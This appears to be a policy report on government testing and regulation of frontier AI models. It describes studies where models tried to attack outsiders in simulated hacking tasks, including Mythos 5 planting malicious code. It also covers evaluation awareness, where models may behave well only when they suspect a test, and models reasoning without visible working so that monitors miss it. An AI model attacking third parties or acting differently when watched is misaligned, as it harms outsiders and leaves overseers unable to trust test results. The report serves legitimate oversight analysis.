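The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether only Mythos 5 behaved this way. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider.

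| Model | Share of runs | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It mostly cited practical obstacles, and often ran out of room |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | In 24% of runs it stated that the results were fabricated |
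| Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | The same |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It mostly cited practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked impractical, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This is more encouraging, although the model may have detected what the researchers were looking for.

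Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledged that their work covers only hacking challenges, takes place in simulations, and relies heavily on the models' own written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify. They had no details of how the developers trained the models, so their explanation that training had favoured finishing the task remains a hypothesis. The institute's experiment can't settle whether newer models had improved because of better training or because they recognised the test, a question on which Anthropic and the institute disagreed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

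### When a model suspects a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can distort results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being checked, or badly because no real person can be hurt.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. The figure for Mythos 5 was 2 per cent in the 100 challenges.

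Bayes' theorem shows how much this could matter. Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure that Heron is well behaved. A badly behaved version would attack outsiders in 5 per cent of scenarios, but never when it suspected a test. The testers run 100 scenarios and see no attacks.

If Heron never suspects a test, a badly behaved version would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of a clean record across the 100 scenarios. The likelihood ratio is about 169, and the officials should now be more than 99.9 per cent sure that Heron is well behaved. But if Heron suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, a badly behaved version would have an 82 per cent chance of a clean record. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the officials' confidence should rise only to just under 92 per cent, about the same as if they had run four scenarios and Heron had suspected none of them.

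This is the worst case, because it assumes that suspicion always prevents bad behaviour. A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, in which case the clean record keeps its full value. Officials therefore need to know how often suspicion changes a model's behaviour, and the research on that is mixed.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert bad behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and less common when they added it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites two more studies with similar findings. In one, by Aranguri and Bloom, awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models' remarks about being in a test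 had little effect on their behaviour. The effect probably differs between models and between tests, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

Developers could publish how much test awareness affects their audit results. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the audit's results for test awareness.

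To keep a model from recognizing a test, testers can make the setting more realistic. The AI Security Institute has been trying to do this, but models also keep getting better at telling tests from real use. Testers can also adjust a model's internal workings to suppress this recognition and see whether its behavior changes, but that requires much deeper access than an ordinary account provides. Apollo Research (2026) warned that without such access, governments may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control.

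Reading what the model writes while it thinks is the easiest method, but it is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded from the institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Such a model might also realise that it is being tested without writing that down, and testers who search its written reasoning for suspicion would then undercount such cases.

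Bad behaviour keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take it seriously even when the model has written that everything around it is simulated. Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was simulated, and often gave reasons that did not support the claim. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was artificial, although many human programmers keep such a file.

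### How independent a state tester is

A test is independent if the developer neither controls nor pays for its design, conduct and reporting. State tests are more independent than tests by a firm Alder has hired, because Alder can't replace the government with a more agreeable tester. But developers in Britain and the United States give state testers access voluntarily, so a tester who needs next year's model has some reason to avoid offending the company this year, even if nobody mentions it.

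The testers can depend on companies for computing power and tools as well as for the models. In June, Anthropic promised computing power for government tests. This is useful, but a tester who relies on it may have to ask the company for more to follow up a bad result. In the 100 hacking challenges, the institute used its own version of Petri, a testing program that Anthropic created, and Anthropic's Opus 5 ran the scenarios. There is no sign that this favoured Anthropic, since one of its models came out worst, but a blind spot in Opus 5 could have affected the results for all eight models.

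State testers may have the same personal ties to developers as private testers do. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by making staff wait before joining a company they have tested, but recruiting would then be harder.

State testers also answer to politicians. CAISI works under the same commerce secretary who blocked and then cleared Anthropic's models in June. The 2024 announcement was about safety research and ways to reduce risks, while the 2026 one puts more weight on national security and international competition. A government could prefer good results if it wants to sell American AI abroad, or bad ones if it is quarrelling with a developer. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result, but so few results are published that outsiders would struggle to tell.

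The British institute's handling of the July incident is probably the best evidence of its independence. The institute published its own mistakes within about a week, named the models responsible, and arranged for METR to review the incident. It agreed with Anthropic on who could read the full transcripts, but the two organisations published separate analyses, which disagreed in places.

### The case for secret results and the case against

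Some secrecy is justified. Publishing test questions would let developers train on them, as with the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, and publishing successful jailbreaks would help criminals until Alder fixed the faults. Developers might also offer less access if they expected a government report to reveal their trade secrets.

The drawbacks of secrecy are less obvious because they affect people who never see the file. Other researchers can't spot badly designed tests, and hospitals don't learn what to prepare for. A company can advertise a favourable verdict that nobody can check, as with CAISI's reported praise for Fable 5's safeguards. If the testers make a mistake or a minister pressures them, the secrecy that protects the public also shields those officials from scrutiny.

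Most good reasons for secrecy concern methods, so they don't justify hiding everything else. Officials who tested Heron could publish the dates, the version, the hours spent, the number of different techniques, and how many attempts succeeded, without publishing any prompts. Anyone could then apply the rule of three to those figures. If the totals were sensitive too, an auditor with a security clearance could read the full report and publish a signed statement that the government's summary was fair. The government could release the rest once Alder had repaired the faults.

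## What can be enforced against an AI developer

If a government test shows that Alder misled officials about Heron, whether Alder faces consequences depends on enforceability, meaning whether someone with power can detect a broken claim and penalize the company for it. The table applies four questions to officials' main instruments and to an older instrument used for driverless cars.

| Instrument | Which claims it binds | Who can check | What a breach costs | Used by early December 2026? |
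|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, its statements about catastrophic risk and its incident reports | The state's Attorney General, relying mainly on published documents and tips | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The state's financial regulator and Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |
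| The EU's AI Act | Duties to test models, reduce risks and report incidents, and answers to the Commission | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to models | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and limits on sale | No known fine |
| Lutnick's letter of 30 June 2026 | Anthropic's promises | The Commerce Department, as far as Anthropic lets it see | The licence requirement can return | Not since the letter |
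| California's permits for driverless cars | The safety of the cars and the company's account of it | Two state regulators | Loss of the permit, and fines | Yes, against Cruise in 2023 |

### California holds developers to their own rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its fines apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

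These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a report on its abilities, its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. They also send that office assessments of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

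A developer can violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework. Companies promised in Seoul to write frameworks and follow them, but nobody could punish them for breaking that promise. In California, breaking it can now lead to a financial penalty. The developer still chooses the framework's wording. If Alder's framework requires 300 hours of attacks on every new model, launching Heron after 200 hours is a violation. Almost nothing would violate a requirement for "appropriate testing", so Alder's lawyers would prefer that wording.

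An early accusation under the law depended on this sort of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods. By early December, the Attorney General seems to have announced no action over this or any other alleged breach.

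SB 53 also leaves out much of what worries the officials about Heron. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. For hacking, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which criminals used Heron to shut down one hospital would probably meet neither condition. Alder could therefore make a false statement about that danger without breaking SB 53, unless it also misstated how well it was following its framework.

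*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the disclosures. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. It gives no office a general power to inspect a model, and legislators dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits before passing it. The state keeps incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Employees may be the best source of information about violations. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law lets whistleblowers sue a company that retaliates against them.

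### New York's smaller fines and stronger regulator

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. From January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows.

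The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But they gave the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could prevent some of the vagueness that California allows by using that authority to specify what a framework must contain.

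The federal government may try to block New York's RAISE Act. Eight days before Governor Hochul signed the original act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could be one of the targets.

### Europe's code and the Commission's powers

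Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that governments often disagree about such definitions even when their broad approaches are similar.

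A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give the EU AI Office a framework and a report on each model, and in most cases to bring in independent outside evaluators. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights. Hacking is among the risks they must always assess, so the code covers the use of Heron by criminals, which SB 53 mostly does not.

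A company that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it is obeying the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and it can order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers, as it did with Facebook over the WhatsApp merger. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding through a formal decision. If Alder made such an offer, it would then know what it had to do and that the Commission could punish it for failing to do it.

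No fine on a developer of a general-purpose model seems to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to act. The Commission took about nine months to fine Facebook after WhatsApp announced its new terms, and two years to fine the social network X after opening a case under the EU's rules for online platforms. But a developer might replace a model several times during a two-year investigation.

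### The fines against the value of a launch

A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose Alder earns $20 billion a year, and Heron brings in $8 million of revenue a day. If a false statement gets Heron onto the market a month early, Alder gains $240 million before costs.

| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Share of the month's revenue | Chance of detection needed to deter Alder |
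|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.4 per cent | Even certain detection is not enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 1.25 per cent | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 250 per cent | More than 40 per cent |

Alder's figures are invented, but fines under the state laws would still be small relative to revenue if the figures were more realistic. California can fine only companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so its maximum fine for one violation is less than 18 hours of a company's revenue. The EU's fine of up to 3 per cent of annual revenue is equal to about 11 days' revenue.

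A prosecutor could count several violations, but would need 240 for the penalties under SB 53 to match what Alder gained. A lawsuit would also require Alder to hand over internal documents, and customers might leave. If its shares traded publicly, investors who had relied on the false statement might sue as well.

Small fines can still enforce duties that are cheap to perform. Publishing a framework costs Alder far less than $1 million, so it has little reason to refuse. SB 53 will therefore probably make developers publish documents, but it is much less likely to keep them honest when that would delay a launch.

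### Promises in a letter from the government

The promises that Lutnick listed in his letter to Anthropic carry no fine. Neither side has published a contract, and an official's list of what a company will do does not obviously create one. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but to treat a broken promise as a lie, prosecutors would have to show that Anthropic never meant to keep it.

The government can instead bring back the licence requirement. This is a powerful threat, partly because officials would not have to prove that Alder had broken a promise. Few executives would defy an order and keep serving foreign users, because wilfully breaking export law can mean up to 20 years in prison. Fable 5 was off the market for about 18 days, and losing Heron for that long would cost Alder $144 million, or 144 times California's largest fine for one violation.

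That freedom also makes the threat less effective, because a penalty discourages a developer from breaking its promises only to the extent that keeping them makes the penalty less likely. Suppose a long block would cost Alder $1 billion, and Alder has a 30 per cent chance of suffering one if it breaks its promises. The expected cost is $300 million, which is more than the $240 million it could gain by breaking them. But suppose officials might also block Heron for political reasons, so that Alder has a 20 per cent chance of a block even if it keeps every promise. Keeping its promises then reduces the risk by only 10 percentage points, which is worth $100 million, so Alder does better by breaking them.

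An unpredictable threat can also discourage honesty. Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but the June block followed a report of a jailbreak. A developer that fears a similar block may classify fewer jailbreaks as significant so that it has fewer to report.

Companies normally use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to overturn an arbitrary government decision, but Congress exempted decisions under the main export control law from that act's provisions on judicial review. If the government blocked a model again, the developer would mostly be unable to use this route, though it could still make other legal arguments.

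- **The Commerce Department exceeded its powers.** The department had itself advised that using software remotely is not an export. The developer could add that Congress must speak clearly before an agency makes a decision of great economic importance, a principle called the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that this doctrine is one reason an approval system for AI would need new legislation.
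- **The process was unfair.** The developer could argue that officials took away something valuable without explaining why or giving it a chance to reply. Mark and Scher think that a properly designed approval system would have little trouble with such claims. Lutnick's letters set no criteria for restoring the controls and promised no hearing, so they would be harder to defend.
- **The order restricted speech.** This argument is harder to win if the order concerns access to a hosted model rather than the publication of research.

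Judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, and a lawsuit could easily outlast the commercial life of the model. The developer would also be suing the department that tests its next model. These are good reasons to negotiate instead, and they help explain why no court ruled on the June order. The closest it came was a lawsuit by a customer, which was soon dropped.

The administration has continued to make demands without new legislation. In early December 2026, the White House's "SI Force" gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

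### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. It needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without drivers, and permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

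Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video of the crash, but didn't tell them about the dragging. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise said it played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had planned to rely on the video to show what happened, and that a poor internet connection might have prevented officials from seeing all of it. The firm did not conclude that staff had meant to deceive the DMV, but it criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

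The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

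The fines came later and totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the roughly $10 billion that General Motors had invested in Cruise. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal highway safety agency. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report with that agency. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension was not the only reason the service ended, but it did far more damage than the fines.

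The DMV could stop the cars without going to court or proving that Cruise had intended to mislead it. Unlike Lutnick in June 2026, the DMV announced its reasons and told the company what it had to do to get the permits back. So Cruise's rivals could see that giving regulators a full account would help them keep their own permits.

A similar omission by Alder would be harder to discover. Cruise's crash happened on a public street, it had a victim, and another agency had the video. If Heron helped somebody break into a hospital's computers, most of the evidence might be in logs that only Alder could read. A permit for Heron would therefore need to give officials access to those logs, or they would rarely learn of a reason to suspend the permit.

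### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Proof before release | Who tests the model | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
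| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Enough to win the regulator's approval | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | That the model meets the government's safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block the release, and the developer is liable for some harm to others |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least proof. Under the July version, the biggest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. These details may have changed, since Rep. Lori Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service.

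The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency powers that would have made the June block much less arbitrary. The Secretary could stop a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the longer order only with a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million a day. At the maximum penalty, Alder would lose money by selling Heron, but a developer earning $50 million a day might not.

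The July text also made these powers the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented what happened in June, because Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future Secretary could cite the same risk.

The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Too little evidence would therefore count against the developer, as it has against drug companies since 1962. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer refused approval under a statute could at least ask whether officials had followed the statute, which is difficult when the framework is secret.

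The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. The government could also require limits on how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project looks like such an action. A criminal's deliberate use of Heron would less clearly qualify, because Heron would be doing what its user asked.

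None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties of the kind in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It grew out of months of negotiation between Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, who had long wanted a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### Capture, free speech and delay

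One objection to stronger rules is the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Big developers can afford lawyers and auditors that smaller rivals can't, so they may welcome rules that keep those rivals out. The revenue thresholds in the state laws reduce this risk by exempting small companies.

Capture can also happen when experts change jobs. After working on Ziosi's report about how California should implement SB 53, one writer joined Anthropic and another joined the state office that receives incident reports. Dean Ball, who criticised the June block and advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they are not evidence of bad advice. But they show how few people have the necessary expertise, and a regulator would have to recruit from the same group.

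The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act have a more direct conflict of interest if the developers they assess also hire them, as the July version proposed. Licences and a ban on misrepresentation would help, and the yearly report on the organisations' independence that the bill asked the government's auditors to write might help too. But many of the auditors in Gujarat were dishonest even though they could lose their certificates, so assigning assessors at random and paying them from a central fund would probably do more.

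Daniel Bernstein raised the free speech objection in the 1990s, when he challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval system with proper procedures even if they treated models as speech. They think a law requiring AI research to be kept secret would be much harder to defend. Their prediction about weights is plausible, since weights are instructions for a computer rather than information for a reader, but no court has settled the question.

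Disclosure laws raise a different, free-speech problem because they force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. SB 53 is probably safer from a similar challenge where it requires companies to report facts, such as whether a security breach occurred, than where it requires their opinions about how dangerous their models might be.

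Critics also worry that rules will delay useful products or be out of date by the time they apply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) therefore defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Mark and Scher, who favour an approval system, concede that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start, and a company that releases two models a year would release three in that time.

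Legislators can prevent long delays by letting a developer launch if officials miss a deadline, but this weakens the requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal of this kind, under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block any of them. It concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If CAISI took four weeks to test each model and could test only one at a time, five developers that each submitted a model at the same time would wait up to 20 weeks for results. With a 30-day deadline, four of the five could launch before CAISI had finished testing their models.
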